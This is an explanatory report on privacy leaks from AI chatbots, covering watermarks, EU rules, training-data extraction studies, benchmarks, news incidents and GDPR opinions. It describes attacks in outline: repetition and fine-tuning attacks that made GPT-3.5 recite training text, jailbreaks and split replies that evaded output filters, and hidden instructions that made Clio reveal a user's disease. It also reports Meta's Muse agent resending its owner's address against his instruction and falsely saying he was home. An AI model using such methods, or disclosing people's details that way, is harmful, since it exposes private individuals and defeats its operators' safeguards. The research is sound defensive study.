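Anthropic says that heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can make Claude's text watermark undetectable, but that light editing probably won't remove it completely. A translation produced by Claude carries a new mark, because Claude chooses every word. For images, OpenAI says that screenshots, resizing and changes of file format can remove the signed label in a file's metadata, and that SynthID is more durable because it is part of the image. Neither company reports in these documents how often the marks survive such changes.

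The z-score formula gives a rough estimate of how much editing would weaken a green-list mark. A token keeps its colour only if neither it nor the token before it changes. If an editor randomly replaces one token in ten of the 200-token text above, 81% of the pairs survive and the expected z falls from 5.7 to 4.6. If the editor replaces half, only a quarter of the pairs survive and z falls to 1.4, well within the range of chance. A text would have to be 16 times longer to reach 5.7 after such an edit. SynthID-Text's scores depend on the four preceding tokens, so its marks could be more sensitive to scattered changes.

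Personal data survives editing much better than a watermark does. Paraphrasing a chatbot's answer can remove the watermark while leaving a person's address intact, and copying only the address carries over almost none of the watermark.

### Marks that identify users

A provider could give each user a different key, so that the watermark would show whose account had produced a text. This might help investigators find someone who used a chatbot to collect home addresses. But it could also expose a user who had asked a chatbot to correct their anonymous posts about depression, because anyone with access to the keys could link the posts to the user's account.

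Such a system could also identify the wrong person. If a provider with 100 million users tested a text against every key, there would be about an even chance that at least one uninvolved user's key would reach a z-score of 5.7.

Anthropic states that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. Another way to trace a text is to store everything a model writes and search the records for a match. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this also raises privacy concerns, because the provider must keep every interaction.

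### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Many providers now add watermarks because of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Businesses that use these systems must label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Chatbots must also tell users that they are talking to an AI system.

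Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Jarovsky (2026) writes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers who fail to mark their output face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can meet these duties. It is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act. Companies that sign the part for providers commit to marks that are effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

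Short replies are also a difficult case for the code. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said in an interview that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A reply that gives out one person's address is usually much shorter than that.

These rules are meant to let people know when content comes from AI. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says they aim to reduce deception and manipulation, and Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) adds that such content could erode trust in public information. The Act deals with one serious privacy harm separately, through a ban since 2 December on AI systems that make realistic sexual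 images of identifiable people without their consent. The marking rule does not limit what a model may reveal about anyone, so a chatbot that gives a stranger Ben's home address can still comply with it fully.

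## Extraction tests on commercial chatbots

Commercial chatbots use several controls at once, and outside researchers can test only their combined effect. With an open model, researchers can switch a control on or off and check the output against the training data. The companies behind commercial chatbots keep their training data secret, so researchers need another way to tell memorised text from invented text.

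### Matching outputs against a web archive

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, used public data as a substitute for the secret training data. They merged four published collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a 9-terabyte archive. They counted an output as memorised if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, that also occurred in the archive. To choose this length, they measured how much text recent news articles share by coincidence. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

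To search the archive quickly, the researchers built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. A program can then find a passage by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, which takes about 43 steps for nine trillion characters.

A match is good evidence of memorisation, but a missing match is only weak evidence against it, because the archive holds only part of the web. The researchers also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 online, while the archive contained only 70. They accepted slightly altered copies in the hand search, which explains some of the difference. The archive method therefore gives a lower bound on memorisation, and the true figure may be more than twice as high.

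The archive method can also overcount memorized text by including passages that the model could have guessed. To rule this out, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares a passage's probability with the probabilities of similar passages from outside the training data. Outsiders often cannot see these probabilities in a commercial chatbot. Guessing is less of a concern in the main attack on ChatGPT, because the prompts contained none of the text that came out.

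### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT, thousands of random snippets of web text. Open models often continue such snippets with memorised text. Of the 50 million tokens that GPT-3.5 wrote, only 0.02% were part of a match, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to chat.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, reports rates of 0.08% and 2.48% from a smaller test. The large gap between the two models is therefore more reliable than either rate. None of these figures applies to everyday conversations, since few users send a chatbot random snippets.

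GPT-3.5 might have memorised very little, or its chat training might have kept memorised text out of its answers. To find out which, the researchers looked for a request that would make the model abandon its chat behaviour. They found that when they gave it a certain kind of repetitive task, it eventually stopped and wrote unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but about 3% of the tokens were part of a match. For $200, the researchers collected over 10,000 different memorised passages (27,171 in the 2025 version). The longest was over 4,000 characters.

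The researchers had probably found only a small part of what the model could reproduce. A standard estimate of the chance that the next find will be new is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of finds. Over 93% of the passages had appeared once and 4% twice, which puts the chance at roughly 80%. The researchers' own extrapolation gave at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, and they suspected the true number was in the hundreds of millions.

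The researchers then took the 1,000 longest passages and gave each model everything except the last 50 tokens. GPT-3.5 completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had written all of them during the attack. The related model without chat training completed 75%. An auditor who used only this standard test would have concluded that GPT-3.5 had memorised almost none of the passages.

### How much of it was personal data

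Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal data, using pattern rules and a language model, then looked up each item in the archive to exclude invented ones. In 16.9% of the outputs, at least one item was also in the archive. These outputs made up 85.8% of those that seemed to contain personal data.

A match in the archive is stronger evidence of memorisation for a phone number than for a common name. If the archive held 100 million different ten-digit phone numbers, an invented number would match one of them only 1% of the time. A common name would almost certainly be in the archive even if the model had memorised nothing about that person. The paper says that the attack recovered the details of "dozens of individuals", although 16.9% of 15,000 outputs is about 2,500. Many of those outputs may have contained business contacts or repeated the same people's details.

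The 2025 version gives a narrower figure, which is that 1,455 of 15,309 outputs (9.5%) contained a phone number or email address. It relies on pattern rules and does not say that anyone looked the items up. It also describes these outputs as ones in which the model had already abandoned its task, so the rate per attempt would be lower. (The 2025 version contains another figure of 16.9%, but that is a share of tokens from a different attack.)

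### What OpenAI changed

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published it 90 days later, in November. By then, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), OpenAI had begun to reject requests of the kind that the attack used. Breitenbach and Wood work on security at Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models. In January 2024, their team found that a close variant still worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported it on 24 January, and OpenAI was blocking it by 29 January.

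The evidence consists of a few examples. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual in matching runs of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, all too short to meet the 50-token standard. GPT-4 recited a passage from the Bible. Both texts are widely available on the web, so the examples show that the filter had a gap, but not how much personal data could get through it.

OpenAI's fix filtered requests but left the memorised text in the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues showed this with a second attack, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the models to continue text instead of chatting. They used 1,000 passages from the first attack as training examples, then collected 1,000 outputs from each model. The share of outputs containing a match to other text rose from 0.3% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 1.0% to 20.5% for GPT-4.

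The researchers found phone numbers or email addresses in only three of these outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. The second attack made GPT-3.5 recite much more text than the first, but with far fewer contact details per output, so a high rate of recitation is a poor guide to how much personal data a model will reveal.

The first attack was much less effective on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model stopped doing its task in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens it then wrote were copied, from 23 documents.

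### Books from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, in August and September 2025, using 13 books. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more.

The score is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. A program finds the matching runs of words, joins runs separated by only a few differing words, and discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This standard is strict enough that GPT-4.1 scored zero when it retold a scene from *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters and events but in different words.

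The best-known results concern the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book | Jailbreak attempts before it complied | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

These were the best runs; in most experiments, the researchers recovered 10% of the book or less. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced whole books almost completely, and it did so with four. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training had ended, and none could continue it.

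The safeguards that hindered extraction differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the first request until the researchers used a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 later refused again, usually at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers obtained more text by starting again from later chapters. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at first, but after several replies Google's recitation filter returned empty answers until the researchers changed their requests and settings. Spreading the text over many short replies also helped the researchers evade output filters, perhaps because a filter that checks each reply separately cannot detect how much of the book the model has already reproduced.

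Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the products, because they chose different settings for each model. They told the four companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day waiting period ended in December.

Books are an imperfect stand-in for personal data. Popular novels occur in training text far more often than most people's details, and the researchers mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. The attacker also knows how a famous novel begins and can check the output against a printed copy. Someone looking for Ben Morgan's address may not know the words that come before it on a web page or whether the model's answer is right.

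Short items are in one respect easier to extract than long ones, because fewer tokens have to be correct. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰) but a five-token phone number 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model that never reproduces a long passage in tests could therefore still disclose phone numbers. The safeguards may also differ, since a company can train a model to refuse requests for song lyrics and novels without making it less likely to disclose addresses.

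### Personal data in images

Personal data can also reach a chatbot in a picture. For *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images of sticky notes, each with one invented personal detail. They showed these to four commercial models with a message in which the user claimed to own the note and asked for help reading it. They counted a disclosure only if the model wrote out the whole detail. Each type of detail appeared in 49 to 75 images.

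| Type of detail | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini-3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 94.4% | 78.9% | 100.0% | 50.7% |
| Phone number | 87.3% | 73.0% | 85.7% | 23.8% |
| Email address | 77.6% | 79.6% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| PIN | 82.5% | 63.2% | 29.8% | 77.2% |
| Social security number | 89.0% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Password | 65.3% | 62.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Software access key | 54.0% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
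| Credit card number | 34.7% | 34.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| All types | 74.4% | 60.6% | 38.2% | 20.4% |

GPT-5.2 almost always protected card numbers and social security numbers but read out most phone numbers and every date of birth. Its training may have taught it to protect certain well-known formats rather than private information in general. Grok-4's low disclosure rates are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect poor reading rather than caution. In one published example, it wrote out a social security number with some digits missing, and the response was counted as safe.

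Claude 4 Sonnet disclosed the detail in 372 cases and added a privacy warning in 331 of them. A program that checked for cautious language first would have counted those answers as refusals and put the rate at about 28%.

Whether these disclosures are failures depends on who is asking. If the user owns the note, reading it aloud and adding a warning is a good answer. But the model cannot check who owns the note, and the same answer would help someone who had photographed it on a colleague's desk.

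The reason given for the request made a large difference. On 96 of the images, Claude's rate ranged from 38.5% to 86.5% across three versions of the message, and GPT-5.2's ranged from 36.5% to 72.9%. Grok-4's stayed at 18.8%. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found larger effects in a text test that kept the personal data the same and changed only the form of the request. GPT-5 leaked data in 0% to 93.4% of cases, and Gemini 3 in 0.4% to 98.6%. A single average for either model would therefore depend mostly on the mix of requests in the test.

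Wang and colleagues then added an instruction to protect personal data, of the kind a business can give its chatbot. Disclosures fell to zero for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 and to 2.2% for Claude, but stayed at 60.6% for Gemini-3 Flash. Yet the same kind of instruction cut Gemini's rate from 89.6% to zero when the details came as plain text, and from 50% to zero on 24 real screenshots. The researchers conclude that something about the sticky-note images makes the instruction ineffective. The rate would also have stayed the same if the instruction had not reached the model in that run, so this result needs repeating.

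Instructions seem to work less well when a model acts as an agent and passes information to other programs. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents had access to four protected facts about a person, such as income and occupation. They leaked at least one fact in 20 of 30 sessions without any visible rule and in 8 of 30 with the strictest rule. The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaked in all six sessions without a visible rule and in none of six with the strictest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions in both cases. Six sessions are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a developer cannot assume an instruction will work on every model.

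### Anthropic's summaries of user chats

Providers also study their users' conversations, and the reports they publish could disclose what someone told a chatbot. Anthropic's system for this, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, protects users with several layers:

1. A small language model summarises each chat, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 chats.
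3. A larger model writes a short description of each group.
4. Another model rates how well each description protects privacy, and the system removes those with low ratings.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of this system on their own computers. Their attacker knows a few facts about a user and wants to learn which disease the user has. The attacker starts conversations that resemble the user's, so that the system puts them in the same group. Instructions hidden in the attacker's conversations then lead the larger model to reveal the disease in its description.

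The researchers mixed 100 invented medical chats, one at a time, into 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models in the copy, the best version of the attack named the right disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a language model that guessed from those three facts alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description stated a disease, answered in 17% of cases and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy that used Qwen models, but Anthropic had not designed the instructions for those models.

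In this system, a failure in one layer made a failure in the next more likely. Before any attack, the small Claude model left the disease in 49 of its 100 summaries and the person's age in 22, and these details then helped the attacker's chats end up in the right group. Layers protect well if they fail independently, since three that each missed one leak in ten would together miss only one in 1,000.

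The rating model, the last layer, flagged none of the 163 descriptions the researchers gave it, although the attack had correctly extracted a disease from each. More than half received the best possible rating, often with the explanation that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. As with the facts about Maria Costa, the danger comes from combining such details.

The attack succeeded much less often as the number of chats grew. An attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently extract the disease from 26% of the target chats when the copy processed 1,000 chats, from 8% with 10,000 and from 2% with 100,000. The real system is meant to process millions, so the risk to any one user is probably lower still. But the researchers argue that even a few confident extractions are a serious breach.

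They also tested a similar system with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, instead of all of them. The formal guarantee is nearly meaningless at that setting, because e²⁵ is about 72 billion. The noise still helped because it sometimes made the system name an unrelated disease, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. The noise also made the summaries less useful.

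When the researchers reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it in general, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and restricted access. In August 2026, it gave some outside researchers access to the system and published summaries from their studies. It also reported that independent testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations. Their experiment is good evidence that the rating step is unreliable, but it does not show that anyone could carry out the attack on the live system, where the planted chats would be mixed with those of millions of users.

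### Comparing the rates

The table gives the main results from these tests. The rates for ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the book results concern text from training data, while the last two groups concern data that users supplied.

| Model | Published | Control | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, random snippets | 2023 | Preference tuning | Copied tokens, of 50 million | 0.02% |
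| GPT-3.5, first attack | 2023 | Preference tuning | Outputs with personal data found in the archive, of 15,000 | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first attack | 2025 | Preference tuning | Copied tokens after the model left its task | 0.35% |
| GPT-3.5, second attack | 2025 | Preference tuning | Outputs with a copied passage, of 1,000 | 23.7% |
| GPT-4, second attack | 2025 | Preference tuning | Outputs with a copied passage, of 1,000 | 20.5% |
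| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | Tuning and filters | Words of one novel, best run | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | Tuning and filters | Words of one novel, best run | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | January 2026 | Tuning and filters | Words of one novel, best run | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | January 2026 | Tuning and filters | Words of one novel, best run | 4.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | March 2026 | Tuning; then a protective instruction as well | Images whose detail the model wrote out, of 500 | 74.4%; 2.2% |
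| Gemini-3 Flash | March 2026 | Same | Same | 60.6%; 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | Same | Same | 38.2%; 0% |
| Grok-4 | March 2026 | Same | Same | 20.4%; 0% |
| Copy of Clio with Claude models | March 2026 | Redaction and grouping | Chats whose disease the attacker named, of 100 | 39% (22% by guessing) |
| Clio's rating step, four model families | March 2026 | Language model as judge | Leaking descriptions that it missed, of 163 | 100% |

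Extraction rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated over tokens or outputs. If every 1,000-token output contained one copied passage of 50 tokens, the rate would be 5% of tokens but 100% of outputs. For books, the figures from the best runs are also closer to a worst case than to an average.

Only the 16.9% figure measures how often a commercial chatbot revealed personal data from its training text. It comes from a 2023 model and an attack that OpenAI has since blocked.

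### Newer models

No published study appears to have tried to extract training data from the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Their developers may have reduced memorisation, strengthened refusals or both. A low score on the standard completion test would not show that a model had memorised less, since GPT-3.5 also scored low despite having memorised training text.

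Recent tests of commercial models mostly cover information that models receive during use. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits how ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika handle stored details about their users. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) states a limit on how much detail the model may disclose and checks whether its answer stays within it. Two AI judges scored the answers, and they often disagreed. GPT-5 broke the limit in 7.9% of cases according to one judge and 9.6% according to the other, compared with 10.3% and 14.4% for the older GPT-4o. For Claude, one judge found that the rate rose from 8.8% with Sonnet 4.6 to 10.7% with Sonnet 5, while the other found that it fell from 16.0% to 15.2%. Claude's rate therefore depended more on the choice of judge than on which Sonnet model was tested.

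## Reported disclosures, complaints and regulators' findings

Journalists, privacy groups and regulators have documented cases in which chatbots gave out real people's details, mostly in response to plain questions rather than attacks. The details can come from what the model memorised in training, from a live web search or from something a user supplied, and the remedy depends on the source. If someone gets a website to delete their address, a search can no longer find it there, but a model that memorised the page still holds it. Retraining the model without the page would remove the memorised address, but a search could still find it if the page stayed online unchanged.

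### Requests for addresses and phone numbers

In December 2025, the news site Futurism tested Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, by asking for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok gave a correct current home address for 10, an outdated one for 7 and a work address for 4. In about a dozen other cases, it gave details of the wrong people, often in a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused once. It also frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names, which the testers had not requested. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

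Ten out of 33 is 30%. If the names had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 47%, but the article does not explain how the testers chose them.

At least some of the addresses probably came from a live search. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Sherman (2026) points out that Futurism's screenshots show a credit to a data broker, a company that collects and sells people's details. Training Grok to decline such requests or filtering its output could have kept those addresses out of its answers, but cleaning its training data would not have. According to Harrison Dupré, Grok's model card mentions filters that reject harmful requests but does not list requests for personal information among them. xAI's terms of service forbid users to violate anyone's privacy, which leaves the responsibility with the user. The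 company did not respond to Futurism's questions.

In response to the defence that the addresses were already public, Harrison Dupré argues that data brokers' sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok quickly combined their listings with social media, school records and workplace pages. Sherman similarly argues that brokers make people easier to find than paper records do. A stalker has to know roughly where a person lives and visit an office to see a paper record, but needs little more than a name to use a broker's site.

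Sherman also asked four chatbots for "someone's home address", and all four refused. These refusals are weak evidence of protection, because the request named nobody and the chatbots had no address to give. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described only types of source, then listed ten data brokers when asked for them.

In May 2026, Matt Novak, a reporter at the technology site Gizmodo, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years but no longer had, and then an old address (Novak, 2026, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*). Both were in a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US agency in 2016. ChatGPT appeared to have found the document by searching, although a copy in its training data could have produced the same answer. When Novak asked for another number,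 ChatGPT gave him the number of a different Matt Novak.

The table compares the three tests.

| Chatbot | Futurism, December 2025: private people's addresses | Sherman, January 2026: an unnamed person's address | Novak, May 2026: the reporter's own number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Refused once in 33 requests | Not tested | Refused |
| ChatGPT | Refused | Refused | Gave an old number |
| Gemini | Refused | Refused | Refused |
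| Claude | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Meta AI | Not tested | Refused | Not tested |
| Perplexity | Not tested | Not tested | Refused |

The results for Grok and ChatGPT reversed between the first test and the last. xAI may have changed Grok in those five months, but the requests also differed. Grok identified Novak as the person asking about himself, and a journalist's contact details are easier to mistake for public information than a private person's. One reporter's request is too little evidence to rank the products.

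Small differences in the request mattered here too. Gemini would not give Novak's number, but when he typed in a number that he shares freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him. It also gave the two email addresses that he publishes, as a chatbot should if it can tell public details from private ones. Perplexity withheld his phone number but disclosed his username on Signal, a messaging app. A username works as well as a number for contacting someone, but many lists of PII don't include it.

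### Private numbers given out as business contacts

A chatbot can also disclose a private number when nobody has asked about its owner. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, reports that Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight calls or messages meant for businesses between August and October 2026. The first came from an angry customer of an online pharmacy, who sent him a screenshot of Google's Gemini Flash giving Fernando's number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. When Fernando could confirm the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a man looking for work as a cook.

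The mistake exposed the callers' data as well. One woman described her symptoms and asked the price of a gynaecological treatment, and her message arrived with her name and photograph.

Nobody has established why the chatbots gave out this number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports several possible explanations. Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the number may have appeared on business pages and entered the training data that way. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests that the models may have made it up, because they generate some combinations of digits more often than others. Google also suggested that the number was made up. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, so a live search is a less likely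 source, though still a possible one.

Random invention, with every digit equally likely, can be ruled out. If chatbots had made up 10 million mobile numbers, each drawn at random from 100 million possible ones, the chance that any number would come up eight times would be about 1 in 44,000. Either the number was in the training data, or the models are much more likely to generate it than other numbers. Products from two companies gave the same number, which fits a shared source on the web somewhat better, although models trained on similar text might also tend to produce the same digits.

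If Fernando is right about the previous owner, his case resembles the retired florist's. A detector could recognise his number as a phone number but could not determine that it didn't belong to the pharmacy. Checking the number against the pharmacy's own website would catch the error, whether the model had reproduced it from its training data or made it up.

Eileen Guo described similar cases in *MIT Technology Review* in May 2026. In one, which Novak retells, a software developer in Israel started receiving customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

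### Details that users supply

An AI agent can disclose what its user has told it. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* recounts how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle messages about a keyboard he was selling. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price, sent the buyer the address and, when the buyer arrived, wrote that Robb was there, although he was out. Robb says he then told Muse to stop sharing his address and tested the instruction with friends, and that Muse sent the address again. The story is based on Robb's account.

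This disclosure involved neither memory nor search. A filter that masked every address would have made the agent useless for arranging a collection, because the buyer eventually needs the address. Muse needed a rule about timing and consent, for example that Robb must approve a sale before the buyer gets his address. A program outside the model could enforce that rule more reliably than an instruction, which Muse apparently did not follow.

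In early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real people, in many cases to make them sexual, and xAI then restricted the feature. A filter that looks for copied training data would not have caught the altered images, because they showed invented details about a person rather than revealing real ones.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Fernando learned why strangers were contacting him only because one of them sent a screenshot. Most people who get such a call never find out where the caller got the number. Many users who get a wrong number from a chatbot probably give up without calling, or call without mentioning the chatbot, so Fernando's eight contacts could have come from as few as eight answers or from thousands.

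News coverage adds a bias in the other direction, because journalists are less likely to report a test in which a chatbot refuses every request. Futurism's count of 33 names is more useful than a single anecdote, but it covers only one product in one month.

Disclosures can be too rare for a test to find and still affect many people. Suppose a chatbot gives out a private person's number in one of every million questions about businesses, and users ask 100 million such questions a week. There would be 100 disclosures a week, yet a tester who asked 10,000 questions would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one. Incident reports can show that such failures reach real people. They can also reveal kinds of harm that benchmarks leave out, such as a medical question sent to a stranger's phone.

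Researchers have begun to study such requests systematically. In *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab describes a project by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find personal information. In May, the lab said the research was ongoing and gave no results.

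### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended any conversation in which the name "David Mayer" appeared. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

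The filter seems to have been a response to false statements about people. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and about a month later a reader of Techdirt noticed that Hood's name made the chatbot fail. OpenAI soon fixed the problem with "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused an error and that OpenAI would not explain why.

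A filter like this is simple and does exactly what its rule requires, but people share names, so a block on "Ben Morgan" intended for one person would also stop answers about every other Ben Morgan. It can also remove useful information about the intended person. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that ChatGPT would not discuss Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has written extensively about AI, so a student could not use it to learn about his work.

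The blocks also drew attention to the people they protected. Once users knew that one name made the chatbot fail, they tried others and soon had a list of blocked names. This is the simplest form of the side channel in matching filters, where a refusal reveals what is on the blocklist.

Phone numbers suit this method much better than names. Only one subscriber has a given number at a time, so blocking Fernando's number would probably have stopped the calls without affecting anyone else. The block would work whether the model had memorised the number, found it through search or made it up, provided that the filter recognised it with different spacing or a country code. Google and OpenAI would each have to add the block, and remove it if the number passed to a real business.

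### False statements that developers block instead of correcting

The GDPR gives people a right to have companies correct false data about them. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, has used this right against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Fortune (2024) confirmed that he was Max Schrems, the group's founder. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him it could not stop ChatGPT from giving a false date, and it did not disclose where the date had come from. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* adds that OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts.

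Blocking is a poor substitute for correction in a case like this. The model can produce another wrong date of birth for Schrems after a filter blocks the first, because it still has not learned the correct one. A filter that blocks every date of birth for him also blocks the correct answer.

Noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. Fortune (2025) reports that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. But it gave his home town and the number and sex of his children correctly, Euronews (2025) reports. The model could have guessed some of these details, such as the town from his Norwegian name, but would have needed luck to guess them all. The correct details made the false story worse because anyone who knew Holmen would have recognised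 him in it.

OpenAI later updated ChatGPT so that it searches the web when someone asks about a person, and the murder story disappeared. Live search, which probably helped Grok find strangers' addresses, corrected a false accusation here. According to Heise, noyb suspects that the data behind the story is still there. As with models that refuse after preference tuning, a better answer does not prove that the weights have changed, and the false story could return if ChatGPT answered without searching.

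### When a model itself counts as personal data

The Holmen complaint raises the question whether data protection law covers only what a chatbot writes or also what its model has stored. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developer never intended it to output such data. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, in a mathematical form from which someone could recover it. If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to its answers.

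A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The regulator must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that only a company's employees can access may therefore pass even if it would fail once published.

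The test in the opinion is strict because it applies to "any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 people's records has a 25% chance of disclosing the phone number of each of ten people and would disclose nothing about the other 9,990. The average chance is 0.025%, but the model fails the test for those ten. The measured differences between rare and repeated email addresses suggest that real models have this kind of uneven risk.

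Output controls have little effect on this assessment. The EDPB notes that they may lower the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries but may not affect direct extraction, and that regulators must consider both. A filter cannot make a model with published weights anonymous, since anyone can run the model without it. For a closed model, a filter could help with queries, but the developer would still have to address direct extraction. Differential privacy and careful choice of training data can reduce both likelihoods, and the EDPB's opinion describes using effective privacy techniques in training as crucial.

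According to the EDPB, passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks, and a new attack can still succeed, as happened with GPT-3.5. A company must document its safeguards and tests. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures work, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Filters and watermarks have a larger role in the opinion's discussion of legitimate interest. A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest and people's rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can tip this balance in the company's favour, because they can prevent a model from repeating personal data. It also mentions watermarks as a way to reduce the unlawful reuse of AI output, and training that removes or suppresses personal data as a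 way to help people exercise their rights. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count in the company's favour.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the regulator may order the deletion of the model, provided this is proportionate. The opinion guides national regulators and does not rule on any particular model.

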